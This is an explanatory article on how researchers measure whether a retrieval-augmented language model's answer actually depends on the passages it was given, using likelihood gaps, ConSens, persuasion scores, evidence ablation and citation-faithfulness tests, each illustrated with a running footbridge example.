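# Measuring how much an AI system's answer depends on the evidence it was given

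## What does it mean for an answer to depend on its evidence?

A language model that is given documents along with a question can draw on both the documents and what it learned in training. Its answer depends on the documents to the extent that different documents would have led to a different answer, or would have made the same answer less probable. Readers can't tell this from the answer alone, because a year copied from a document looks the same as a year recalled from training. The difference matters when someone gives a model a corrected record, because a model that answers from memory will miss the correction whenever its memory disagrees with the record.

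### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model answers a question in the same way, with the question as the starting text. The textbook chapter *Transformers and Large Language Models* uses the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The model assigns a high probability to "Charles" as the next token and, once "Charles" has been appended, to "Darwin".

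The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place. For an input x and an answer a made of tokens a₁ to aₙ:

P(a | x) = P(a₁ | x) × P(a₂ | x, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | x, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model splits "1931" into two tokens, "193" and "1", and gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The probability of the answer is their product, 0.4. Researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (−0.693 − 0.223 = −0.916). The closer the sum is to zero, the more probable the answer. Extra tokens can only lower the product, so "It opened in 1931" and "1931" get different probabilities even though a reader learns the same thing from both.

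Training adjusts a model's parameters, the (often billions of) numbers inside it, to make the training text more probable. If a fact appears often enough in that text, the model can later state it without consulting a document. Facts it can state this way are its parametric knowledge. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) combined this knowledge with a searchable collection of documents and named the combination retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In RAG, a search component finds passages relevant to the question, and the system gives them to the model before it answers. The paper showed that developers could update such a system's knowledge by replacing the documents.

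Suppose someone asks what year a town's footbridge opened. The search component finds a passage containing the sentence "The footbridge opened in 1931", and the model answers "1931" and cites the passage. Two models could both do this after very different training. If the footbridge never appeared in a model's training data, the model might give "1931" a probability of 0.02 without the passage. A model trained on many mentions of the footbridge might give it 0.95. With the passage, both might give "1931" a probability of 0.98, and both would print the same year with the same citation.

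### Truth, support, dependence and citation

Readers easily confuse four properties of that answer. It may be true, meaning that the footbridge did open in 1931. The evidence may support it, meaning that the passage, if accurate, gives good reason to accept it. The model may have depended on the evidence. The citation may name the passage the model used. Each of the first three can hold when the next does not.

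Models often answer correctly when the evidence they were given does not support the answer. For example, a passage might describe the footbridge's ironwork but give no date, and the model might still correctly answer "1931". In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved text held enough information for a definite answer. When it did not, the leading models they tested still answered correctly 35–62% of the time. Recall alone cannot explain this, because correct answers remained after the researchers removed the questions that a model could answer with no documents. Some presumably came from combining a partial clue with memory, and some from luck.

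Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, got a similar result with linguistics olympiad puzzles, in which a few example sentences contain everything a solver needs. When they removed examples that a question required, the models rarely declined to answer and were often still right. Whether this is a fault depends on the task. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024) treats recall from memory as harmless in itself, but as a problem when the model is instructed to decline unless the documents contain the answer.

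A passage can also support a false answer. If the footbridge opened in 1913 but the passage misprints the year as 1931, the passage still supports "1931". Joren and colleagues deliberately defined sufficient context so that a context can be sufficient for a wrong answer.

A passage can support an answer that doesn't depend on it. This is true of the second model above if it would have answered "1931" whatever year the passage gave. The usual automatic check on citations cannot detect this because it uses an entailment checker, a separate model that judges whether a passage supports a statement. The checker sees only the passage and the answer, which are the same whether the model copied the year or remembered it. According to *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026), such a check addresses "Could this source support the claim?" but not whether the source caused it.

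In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether an entailment checker could detect answers that came from a model's memory rather than from the evidence. Such answers made up between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test, depending on the model. They measured the checker by AUROC, which is the chance that its score correctly ranks a randomly chosen answer from memory against a randomly chosen answer from the evidence. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The checker's AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.55 on all six models, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

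A detector with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. If 5 out of 100 answers come from memory, a detector that catches 4 of them and wrongly flags 20% of the other 95 raises 23 flags, 19 of which are false.

An answer can depend on a passage without being supported by it. Suppose a model is asked when a footbridge was built, and the passage says only that the town council first discussed the bridge in 1931. If the model answers "1931" because that is the only year in the passage, changing the year would change the answer, but the passage gives no good reason to accept it.

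The last gap is between dependence and citation, because a model can take a fact from one source and cite another. A search component might return a town history that says the footbridge opened in 1931 and a walking guide that mentions the footbridge without a date. The model may take the year from the history and cite the guide. Citations that don't support their sentences are a known weakness of AI research tools. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined reports by 14 models and found that the links worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy scored lowest of the three. If the guide also gave the year, the miscitation would be much harder to catch, since a reader who checked the guide would find 1931 there.

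Abbas and colleagues observe that citing a passage implies both that the passage supports the statement and that the statement came from it. They call these relationships corroborative and contributive, terms taken from *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023). In that paper, "contributive" refers to training data, and Abbas and colleagues extend it to retrieved passages.

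### Citation correctness and citation faithfulness

The best-known attempt to test the second claim is by Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. They call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if it is correct and the document also had a causal influence on the statement. They call one kind of unfaithful citation post-rationalisation, in which the model produces the answer from parametric memory and then cites a document that fits, perhaps only by matching words.

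A faithful citation should meet two conditions, both testable in principle. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its answer or rely instead on other evidence or its memory. If someone adds an irrelevant document, the citation should stay the same. Wallat and colleagues tested the second condition. They judged the first too hard to test directly because a switch to memory happens inside the model.

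The researchers used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained specifically to give answers with citations. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short cited phrase from the model's answer, typically about four tokens long, added it to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase, and ran the model again. In one case, the model was asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, and the researchers added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model named Weathers and cited the Nixon passage along with the two passages it had cited before.

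| Passage that received the phrase | Cases | Phrase came back in the new answer | Model cited the doctored passage for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model, but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited, but for a different phrase | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The paper's headline claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness is too broad. The figure covers only doctored cases in which the phrase reappeared, so it does not estimate how many citations in ordinary use are unfaithful.

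Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the doctored passages might actually support the claim. Given only a doctored passage, the model reproduced the phrase in 14–21% of cases, compared with 30–43% for passages it had originally cited. Most of the doctored passages therefore probably did not contain the claim, though the researchers had expected a rate near zero for the doctored passages and a higher rate than they found for the cited ones.

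Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control run with nothing planted. For passages that the answer already cited elsewhere, counting any citation of the passage gave rates of 79–90% with the planted words and 100% without them, so the high rates came from how the experimenters chose the passages. For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate was zero, and the model moved its citation to the doctored passage in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions and in 2.9% to 14.8% across four datasets.

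At least two differences could explain the drop from 57%. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, including those where the phrase did not return. Counted that way, the 273 citations in the earlier study are 39% of 702. They also allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the doctored passage could be cited only in place of the original, whereas Command R+ cited three documents per phrase on average and could cite both.

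The planting test shows that a few matching words can attract a citation, which is a narrower finding than post-rationalisation as Wallat and colleagues define it. The test does not show that the answer came from memory, because the model may have taken "Carl Weathers" from a genuine passage and then attached citations by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan also suggest that, once the words are in the doctored passage, a model instructed to answer from the passages may be following that instruction when it cites that one. Their own illustration is open to this reading. They added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a cartoon plot summary that already mentioned the Joker, and the citation for Ledger's role as the Joker moved to that summary.

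To find the source of such behaviour inside a model, Van Dort and Heuss ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones switched the citation on or off. For a question about the capital of Uganda, the values at the word "Uganda" in the question did so, although the question was identical in both runs. The values at the answer word were not among those with the most effect. The decision to cite seems to rely on matching names between the document and the question, and the model may make it in parallel with producing the answer. The parallel process is a conjecture, since they did not trace how the model produced the answer.

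### Three questions about dependence

"Did the model depend on the evidence?" is ambiguous. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions that experimenters tend to merge. The first is whether a particular passage is necessary, meaning that the answer changes without it. The second is whether the answer depends on a particular fact, wherever the evidence states it. The third is which passage the model took the fact from.

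Suppose the model is asked about the footbridge and given two passages, a town history and a transcript of a plaque, that both contain the year 1931. If an experimenter removes either passage, the model still answers "1931" because the other remains, but removing both makes it reply that it does not know. The answer therefore depends on the fact, although neither passage is necessary. An experimenter who removed only one passage at a time would wrongly conclude that the model was ignoring its evidence. Yuan and colleagues found duplicated evidence like this for about one question in five in a benchmark of long documents.

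These removals don't show which passage the model took the year from, because the three results would be the same whether it used the history or the plaque. Even if we knew it had used the history, the history would not be necessary, because the model could still get the year from the plaque.

A passage can also be necessary without supplying the answer. Suppose a model is asked when a town's footbridge opened. One passage identifies the footbridge as the Mill Bridge, and another gives 1931 as the year the Mill Bridge opened. The first passage contains no year, but the model may be unable to answer without it. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) tested linked questions like this by weakening each passage's influence inside the model. The answer depended on both passages, but the final choice between answers depended mainly on the one with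 the final fact.

If an answer stays the same after every copy of the evidence is removed, the model can produce it without the evidence, but it may still have used the evidence when it was available. Measures based on probability call for the same caution. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) scores sentences by how much their probability depends on the retrieved text. It warns that this dependence need not match the model's use of a passage, and it does not equate dependence with support.

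Three kinds of measure address these questions. Likelihood measures compare the probability of "1931" with and without the passage in the input. Interventions on the evidence remove the passage, or change its year to 1947, and record what the model then answers. Confirmation measures, developed by philosophers of science, are competing formulas that use such probabilities to calculate how much a piece of evidence raises or lowers the credibility of a hypothesis.

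## What do likelihoods with and without the evidence measure?

The likelihood gap measures how much more probable an answer becomes when the evidence is in the input. To compute it, a program runs the model on a finished answer twice, once with the question and the evidence and once with the question alone. In each run, the program feeds the model the answer's tokens and records the probability it assigns to each one, instead of having it generate new text.

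### The gap, token by token

For a question q, evidence e and answer a, the gap is:

log P(a | q, e) − log P(a | q)

Since an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, the gap splits into one term per token:

log [P(a₁ | q, e) / P(a₁ | q)] + log [P(a₂ | q, e, a₁) / P(a₂ | q, a₁)] + …

The model whose training data didn't mention the footbridge gives "1931" a probability of 0.02 without the passage and 0.98 with it. The two tokens in "1931" might contribute as follows.

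| Token | Probability without the passage | Probability with the passage | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "193" | 0.10 | 0.99 | 2.29 |
| "1" | 0.20 | 0.99 | 1.60 |
| Whole answer | 0.02 | 0.98 | 3.89 |

A gap of 3.89 in natural logarithms means the passage made the answer 49 times as probable. For the model trained on many mentions of the footbridge, the probability rises only from 0.95 to 0.98, so the gap in logarithms is 0.03.

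No probability can exceed 1, so the gap can never exceed −log P(a | q), which is only 0.05 for the second model. A gap near zero therefore shows that the model could already produce the answer, but it doesn't show that the model would ignore the passage. If the passage gave 1947 and the model followed it, the probability of "1931" might fall from 0.95 to 0.01, a gap of −4.55.

Each term is also conditioned on the earlier part of the answer. If an answer states the year twice, the second mention adds almost nothing to the gap, because the model can copy it from the first.

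A measure of dependence has to score the answer the model gave. Some researchers score the correct answer instead, because they want to know whether the evidence was useful. *LLM Microscope* (2025) does this under the name "contextual log-likelihood gain", and *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) does it to compare search components. The two scores can differ. For example, a passage might raise the probability of the correct answer, "1931", from 0.0001 to 0.2, a gap of 7.6 in natural log units, while the model still answers "1913" from memory.

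Statisticians call the gap pointwise mutual information (PMI), and it is also one of the confirmation measures that philosophers have proposed.

### Four scores

Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues proposed an early score of this kind, PMI-Faith, for chatbots that answer from a document (*Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, 2023). It is the likelihood gap with the conversation so far in place of the question. They tested it on 11,059 responses from three older language models. Human annotators had judged 23.3% of the responses to be fully supported by the document. PMI-Faith separated these from the rest with an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.804 for the best rival, which counted words shared by the response and the document. When they left the conversation out of both runs, PMI-Faith's AUROC fell to 0.861, presumably because some replies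 make sense only as part of a conversation.

The annotators judged support, however, not dependence, so the result shows only that the gap can stand in for a check on support.

Nandwani and colleagues also used the gap to choose a chatbot's words as it wrote. Choosing by a mixture of probability and gap produced responses that annotators more often judged faithful to the document. When the program chose tokens by the gap alone, from the whole vocabulary, it produced strings of unrelated words. The gap depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it doesn't measure how plausible an answer is. If the evidence raises an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, the gap is 6.9, higher than the footbridge's 3.89.

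ConSens, from Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *CONSENS*, puts the comparison on a scale from −1 to 1. It starts from perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model: a word with a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50. The score averages the perplexities of the answer's words with an empty context (P_E) and with the evidence (P_C), then rescales the logarithm of their ratio:

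ConSens = 2 / (1 + e⁻ʳ) − 1, where r = log(P_E / P_C)

This simplifies to (P_E − P_C) / (P_E + P_C). The score leaves out words that already appear in the question, along with function words such as pronouns, determiners and conjunctions, because a model can predict these about equally well with or without the evidence. In "The footbridge opened in 1931", only the year might remain. If the year counts as one word, its perplexity falls from 50 to 1.02 for the first model, giving a score of 0.96, while the second model's score is 0.02.

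Perplexity normally uses a geometric mean, but the formula for ConSens uses an arithmetic mean, which lets the most surprising word dominate. The paper's example is the answer "David Baker is a biochemist and computational biologist", in which three words count. "Computational" contributes about 60% of the total without evidence, and "biologist" contributes almost nothing because it is easy to guess after "computational". The answer scores 0.91 with a passage about designing proteins and −0.94 with a passage about an English footballer of the same name. The second score is negative because that passage makes the answer less probable than it is with no passage.

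Vankov and colleagues ran three tests, all with a small scoring model, Llama 3.2 1B:

- They compared answers that ChatGPT had written with a Wikipedia extract in front of it and answers it had written without one. The average scores were 0.83 and −0.34, and the AUROC was 0.92.
- They took 657 questions about biomedical abstracts and deleted the two sentences that each question relied on. The average score for the same answer fell from 0.95 to 0.27, with an AUROC of 0.93.
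- They gave GPT-4o three abstracts at a time and then removed each one in turn before scoring. Removing the right abstract produced the lowest score in 89% of cases, with an AUROC of 0.88.

The second test is the most informative of the three because the passage's topic and vocabulary barely changed. An ordinary measure of similarity between the answer and the passage reached only 0.68 on this test. The scale compresses large effects, and the researchers warn that it cannot show that one document had twice the effect of another.

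PMI-Faith and ConSens follow a single answer. The persuasion score of Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, covers every answer the model might give:

persuasion score = sum over all answers a of P(a | q, e) × log [P(a | q, e) / P(a | q)]

The persuasion score, generally called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is an average of the likelihood gaps, weighted by how probable each answer is with the evidence present. If we count all the other years as one answer, the first footbridge model scores 0.98 × 3.89 − 0.02 × 3.89 = 3.74, and the second scores 0.01. The score is never negative, so it measures how far the evidence moved the model but not in which direction.

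Du and colleagues tested the score on 122 kinds of fact, such as capital cities, with invented statements as evidence. If the score works, statements that got the model to repeat their claim should score higher than statements that did not. On a 6.9-billion-parameter model, this difference was statistically significant for 59% of the open questions but only 34% of the yes-or-no questions. They found the lower figure surprising and suggested that the model's general tendencies around the words "yes" and "no" might explain it. The score did better on a simpler task, ranking statements that mentioned the subject of the question above statements that didn't for at least 95% of open questions on every model they tried.

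*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) added the missing direction with a targeted persuasion score. It measures how far the evidence moves the model's answers toward a target, such as all the probability on "1931". The score is the Wasserstein distance to the target without the evidence minus the distance with it. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. If each answer's probability is a pile of earth, the work is the amount of earth moved multiplied by a weight the researcher sets for each move.

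In the simplest version, every wrong answer is equally far from the target, and the score is the change in the target's probability: 0.96 for the first footbridge model and 0.03 for the second. Other versions treat some wrong answers as closer to the target than others. If the distance were the number of years between two dates, moving a model from 1932 to 1931 would count for much less than moving it there from 1947. That makes sense for film ratings, which the researchers studied, but less sense for the footbridge. A model that switches from 1932 to 1931 because of the passage depends on it just as much as one that switches from 1947.

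The main check used 100 words with four meanings each. A sentence that makes clear which meaning applies should push the model towards that meaning, and the score was significantly positive for all but 7.75% of the 400 meanings. In a second experiment, the model rated films after reading nine favourable reviews and one hostile one. The hostile review had more effect at the start or end of the list than in the middle. The targeted score showed this pattern, but the model's printed ratings did not, because small shifts in probability often leave the top answer unchanged.

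| Score | Model that never met the footbridge | Model trained on many mentions of it |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood gap | 3.89 | 0.03 |
| ConSens | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Persuasion score | 3.74 | 0.01 |
| Targeted persuasion score (simplest version) | 0.96 | 0.03 |

Both persuasion papers approximated the answer by its first token, because calculating the probabilities of all possible full answers takes a lot of compute. This can hide a real change in the answer. If a passage moved the model from "1931" to "1938", the scores could stay at zero because both answers begin with "193". The targeted score also needs a list of possible answers, which is easy to write for ratings from 0 to 9 but impossible for free text.

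### What should replace the evidence?

The size of the gap depends on what the model receives in place of the evidence. The simplest choice is nothing, but that can make the prompt unnatural. For instance, the ConSens prompt includes an instruction to consider a context, which refers to nothing if the context is blank.

Filler keeps the prompt intact but can itself change the model's predictions. In the David Baker example, Vankov and colleagues tried the nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". It raised the perplexity of "computational" from 7,117 to 14,517 and lowered that of "biochemist" from 4,814 to 3,099. The overall score was −0.10, whereas neutral filler would have scored zero.

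An unrelated passage can be much worse than no passage. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, took trivia questions that Gemma3-27B could answer with no documents and added a document retrieved for some other question. The version trained to follow instructions then answered 1.7% correctly and declined to answer 97.6%. The version without that training still answered 89.4% correctly.

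Suppose the second footbridge model behaved like the first of these. Given a passage about beekeeping, it would probably decline to answer, and the probability of "1931" might fall from 0.95 to 0.02. The gap between the real passage and this one would then be 3.89, the same as for a model with no prior information about the footbridge. Nearly all of that gap would come from the model's tendency to decline when a document doesn't help.

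An unrelated baseline is safer when the model has no chance to decline. *Look Where It Counts* (Tiwari, Naik and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions about small details in photographs. It compared the probability of the model's answer when the model saw a close-up of the relevant part of the picture with the probability when it saw a close-up of an irrelevant part. The model also saw the full picture both times. Among the models' most confident answers, the difference in probability separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.97 or more on all three models. This result concerns whether the answer was correct, not how much it depended on the evidence, but it shows that the difference carries information that confidence alone lacks. The advantage disappeared on questions about how objects were arranged, which need the whole picture.

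Other baselines remove something besides the evidence:

- *TrustMargin* (2026) includes a run that keeps the passages and removes the question. This estimates how far an answer stands out in the passages whatever the question is. If 1931 is the only year in a passage, a model may favour it for almost any question about a date.
- *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) scores some multiple-choice benchmarks against a prompt that contains only the word "Answer:". This corrects for answers that are common in general. Applied to the footbridge, it would remove the question as well as the passage, and the second model would get a large gap because the question alone is enough for it to recall the year.
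- The formal definition of the persuasion score averages the model's answers over many possible contexts. It therefore compares a passage with a typical passage, and not with silence.

Correcting for common answers may be unnecessary when the aim is to find out where an answer came from. Abbas and colleagues found that how common a value was in general did not help identify answers that came from memory (AUROC 0.505), and that correcting for it made their detector worse.

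A run without the passage is the best default baseline for measuring dependence on it, because it keeps the question and adds no new text. If the model might react to the mere presence of a document, a second baseline with an unrelated passage would show how much of the gap in likelihood comes from that reaction.

### Tokens, sentences and whole answers

Researchers can add up the token terms or average them. The sum is the exact log-ratio for the whole answer, but it grows with length. If a 100-token answer is in the passage's style, and this makes each token 4% more probable, the sum is 3.92, slightly more than the gap for the footbridge's year.

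Averaging, by contrast, lowers the score when an answer includes tokens that the passage doesn't affect. For the two-token answer "1931", the average is 1.95 per token. If the model puts the year in a 12-token sentence and the passage doesn't affect the other 10 tokens, the average drops to 0.32, even though the year depends on the passage as much as before.

The same thing happens to scores based on average probability. *SCORE* (2026) takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities and measures how far it falls when a claim is missing from the evidence. If the missing claim is the year, the relative fall is 86% for the two-token answer and 28% for the 12-token sentence.

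The alternative is to score only the tokens that carry the disputed fact. Abbas and colleagues compared the options on answers whose source they had established. To do this, they changed a value in the passages and checked whether the model's answer changed too. Averaged across six models, comparing likelihoods over the whole sentence gave an AUROC of 0.67, and ConSens, which drops the uninformative words, gave 0.70. The likelihood gap at the disputed value alone gave 0.77. A similar score, which measures how much entropy changes when the passages are removed, gave 0.79. Entropy is a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

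Much of the benefit of scoring a single token depends on knowing which token matters. The researchers in that comparison knew because they had chosen the value for the experiment, but a system checking ordinary answers would have to find it. When Abbas and colleagues instead scored every number in the answer and kept the most suspicious one, the AUROC for the entropy score fell from 0.760 to 0.668 on one 7-billion-parameter model. This method ranked the right number first in 51% of answers, compared with 26% by chance.

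### Which model does the scoring?

The model that computes the probabilities can be different from the one that wrote the answer. Nandwani and colleagues used a 560-million-parameter model to score text from other models, and ConSens used Llama 3.2 1B to score answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4o. Such small scorers take little compute, and the choice of scorer made little difference to the results. Nandwani and colleagues' main accuracy figure varied by only 0.02 across eight scorers. ConSens did about as well with a 70-billion-parameter scorer as with the smallest one on its first two tests, but the larger scorer did worse on the third (0.82 compared with 0.88).

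However, if a separate model computes the likelihoods, the score measures how much that model depends on the evidence, not how much the generator does. Like an entailment checker, the scorer receives the same text whether the generator copied the year from the evidence or recalled it from training, so it gives both footbridge models the same score. If the scorer's training data didn't include the footbridge, that score is 3.89, even for the model that could have answered without the evidence.

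Vankov and colleagues chose a small scorer partly because earlier research suggested that small models rely more on the context they are given. That is a good reason for using one to check whether an answer fits its passage, but not to learn what a large generator used, because the large model probably remembers many facts that the small one does not. Their first test does not settle whether a small scorer can detect what the generator used. ChatGPT had written half of the answers without the passage, but those answers also differed from the passage in content, and the scorer could have picked them out on that basis alone.

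### When a provider hides the probabilities

A researcher needs the generator's token probabilities to measure how much the generator itself depends on the evidence. Abbas and colleagues point out that closed frontier models do not expose the probabilities this method requires.

A workaround is to ask the same question many times, with and without the evidence, and count the answers. If "1931" comes back 98 times out of 100 with the passage and twice without it, the counts give the same gap of 3.89. This method takes many runs and is less reliable for rare answers. If "1931" never appears in 100 runs without the passage, its probability could still be as high as about 3%, so the researcher can estimate only a lower bound for the gap.

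Another way is to ask the model to state the probabilities in words. *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) tests several prompts for this. A simple prompt has the model judge how likely one answer is. Comparing answers may be easier for a model than judging one alone, so another prompt lists several candidates and has the model divide 100% of the probability among them. This inflates the estimates, because the listed candidates also receive the probability that belongs to unlisted ones. Suppose that, without the passage, a model gives 1931 and four other years a probability of 0.02 each. If the list contained only those five years, each 0.02 would become 0.20. PromptNCE adds an option called OTHER, which can take the remaining 0.90.

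Woodrow and Piech compared the prompts on three tasks that many people had already answered, so they could count the true frequencies. They used Claude Sonnet 4 and 500 examples per task. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 when the estimates put the examples in the right order and 0 when the estimates have no relationship to the true frequencies.

| Task | One answer at a time | Closed list | List with OTHER (PromptNCE) |
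|---|---|---|---|
| First word that comes to mind after a cue word | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Emotion expressed in an online comment | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The OTHER option helped most on the word task, which has more than 10,000 possible answers. It made no difference on the last task, where the list already contained all three possible answers.

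These figures cover only the probability of an answer given its input. The calculation also needs the answer's base rate, meaning how common it is across the whole dataset. When both were estimated by prompting, PromptNCE's correlation with the true PMI was 0.70 on the word task, 0.57 on the emotion task and 0.78 on the sentence task. Substituting the true base rates raised the word and emotion correlations to 0.88 and 0.65, so poor base-rate estimates were a major source of error. Repeating the question would probably not help much, because in a test of the one-answer prompt on 50 word pairs, ten repeated runs agreed closely with each other (0.86) but much less with the truth (about 0.43).

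These experiments did not test whether a model can report its own probabilities. The correct values were how often people gave each answer, but the likelihood gap requires the probability that the answering model itself gives to "1931" without the passage. A model might report that probability as 5% and still answer "1931" nearly every time. The prompt also has to mention 1931 to ask about it, which gives the model a hint it shouldn't have in the no-evidence run. Until someone compares stated probabilities with a model's actual ones on questions like this, counting repeated answers is more trustworthy, though it requires running the model many times.

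## What does removing evidence show?

The likelihood gap compares an answer's probability when the AI system has all of the evidence and when it has none. To find out which parts matter, researchers use ablation, which means removing some of the evidence and leaving the rest.

An experimenter splits the evidence into units, such as documents, paragraphs or sentences, removes one or more, and runs the model on the question with the remaining evidence. The experimenter can then measure how much less probable the original answer has become, or have the model generate a new answer.

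### Rescoring and regenerating

Suppose a passage has one sentence about the footbridge's ironwork, one giving its opening year as 1931 and one about its repainting. An experimenter removes the second sentence. For the model whose training data never mentioned the footbridge, the probability of "1931" falls from 0.98 to 0.02, and it now answers that it doesn't know. For the model trained on many mentions of the footbridge, the probability falls only to 0.95, and it still answers "1931".

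The two designs lead to the same conclusion here, but rescoring can detect changes that regenerating misses. If removing the evidence lowered the probability of "1931" from 0.98 to 0.55, the log-probability would fall by 0.58, but a model that always gives its most probable answer would still answer "1931".

Regenerating the answer without the evidence shows what replaces the old one. The model might decline to answer or invent another year, and rescoring "1931" doesn't show which. Regenerating also works when a provider hides the probabilities. However, someone has to decide whether "the early 1930s" counts as the same answer, and a model that picks its tokens at random may change its answer even when the evidence stays the same.

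### Necessity and sufficiency

Evidence is necessary if removing it changes the model's answer, and sufficient if the model gives the same answer with that evidence alone. Both terms describe the model's behavior, whereas "sufficient context," as Joren and colleagues use it, describes only what a text contains.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built on earlier work to turn the pair into standard scores. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the snippets of text that justify the correct label. It tests classifiers, which choose a label for a text, and it calls necessity "comprehensiveness":

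comprehensiveness = P(label | full text) − P(label | text without the snippets)

sufficiency = P(label | full text) − P(label | snippets alone)

Both formulas measure a loss of probability, so snippets that drive the prediction should have a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score.

DeYoung and colleagues found that words can look like good evidence to a person without affecting a classifier's prediction. On a dataset of medical trial reports, they ranked words by attention weights, which are numbers inside a model that control how much it draws on each word. This ranking matched the words people had marked as evidence far better than a random ranking did (0.506 compared with 0.014, where 1 is a perfect match). But removing either the top-ranked words or random words had almost no effect on the prediction. The classifier was not very accurate, so it may have made little use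 of the text.

Necessity and sufficiency come apart in several ways in the footbridge example:

| Situation | Is one passage necessary? | Is it sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Only one passage gives the year, and the model doesn't know it | Yes | Yes |
| Two passages both give the year | No | Yes |
| One passage names the footbridge as the Mill Bridge, and another dates the Mill Bridge | Yes | No |
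| The model already knows the year | No | Yes, even if the passage doesn't mention the year |

The last row shows why sufficiency alone is weak evidence of dependence. If the model can answer from memory, almost any passage will pass the sufficiency test.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used the pair to improve a model's citations. For a statement a, the whole evidence e and the cited sentences c, their scores are:

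necessity = log P(a | q, e) − log P(a | q, e without c)

sufficiency = log P(a | q, c) − log P(a | q, e)

Here a higher sufficiency score is better. The reward for a citation is the sum of the two scores, in which the terms for the full evidence cancel:

reward = log P(a | q, c) − log P(a | q, e without c)

For the first footbridge model, the reward is 3.89 for citing the sentence with the year and −3.89 for citing the one about ironwork. For the second model, the rewards are 0.03 and −0.03. The right citation still scores higher, but by so little that random variation could reverse the order.

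Chuang and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model sample ten citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward. This raised the model's citation score on a benchmark of long documents from 73.8 to 77.5 out of 100. Training the model on the chosen citations and then sampling again raised the score to 79.1. On one of the five datasets, the reward that combined necessity and sufficiency scored 68.8, compared with 66.6 for necessity alone and 67.0 for sufficiency alone. GPT-4o judged whether the cited text supported each statement, so the gain shows that a reward based purely on dependence can pick out citations that support the answer.

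The reward does not discourage citing too much. Citing all the evidence would earn the whole likelihood gap, because removing the citation would leave no evidence. Chuang and colleagues therefore rejected citations longer than 384 tokens unless they were a single sentence. In training, they also padded the shorter of two competing citations with random nearby sentences, so that the model could not learn to prefer longer citations. Without the padding, the average citation grew to 153 tokens and the score on that dataset fell to 60.5, below the original model's 64.1.

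### Finding the sentences that matter

The SelfCite reward evaluates a citation that someone has already proposed. To search the whole evidence, the simplest method is leave-one-out, which removes each unit in turn and puts it back before removing the next:

score of unit i = log P(a | q, e) − log P(a | q, e without unit i)

Evidence of 100 sentences takes 101 runs of the model, one with everything in place and one for each removal. This can take much more computing than writing the answer did. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combined several shortcuts:

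- **Reusing earlier work.** A model's internal values for a sentence depend only on the text before it, so a program can store the values for everything before the gap. In theory this halves the computing. In practice it made the process about 1.6 times as fast.
- **Starting with paragraphs.** The program removes whole paragraphs, keeps the few with the highest scores, and removes single sentences only from those. With ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, keeping two paragraphs cuts the runs from 101 to 32, and 21 of those use a text one-fifth as long. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, paragraph scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the sums of their sentence scores.
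- **Using a smaller model.** The scores from a 70-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, and of 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter model.
- **Screening.** The smaller model discards most of the sentences, and the large one scores the rest. When the 8-billion-parameter model kept ten sentences, they included 85% of those that stood out for the large model.

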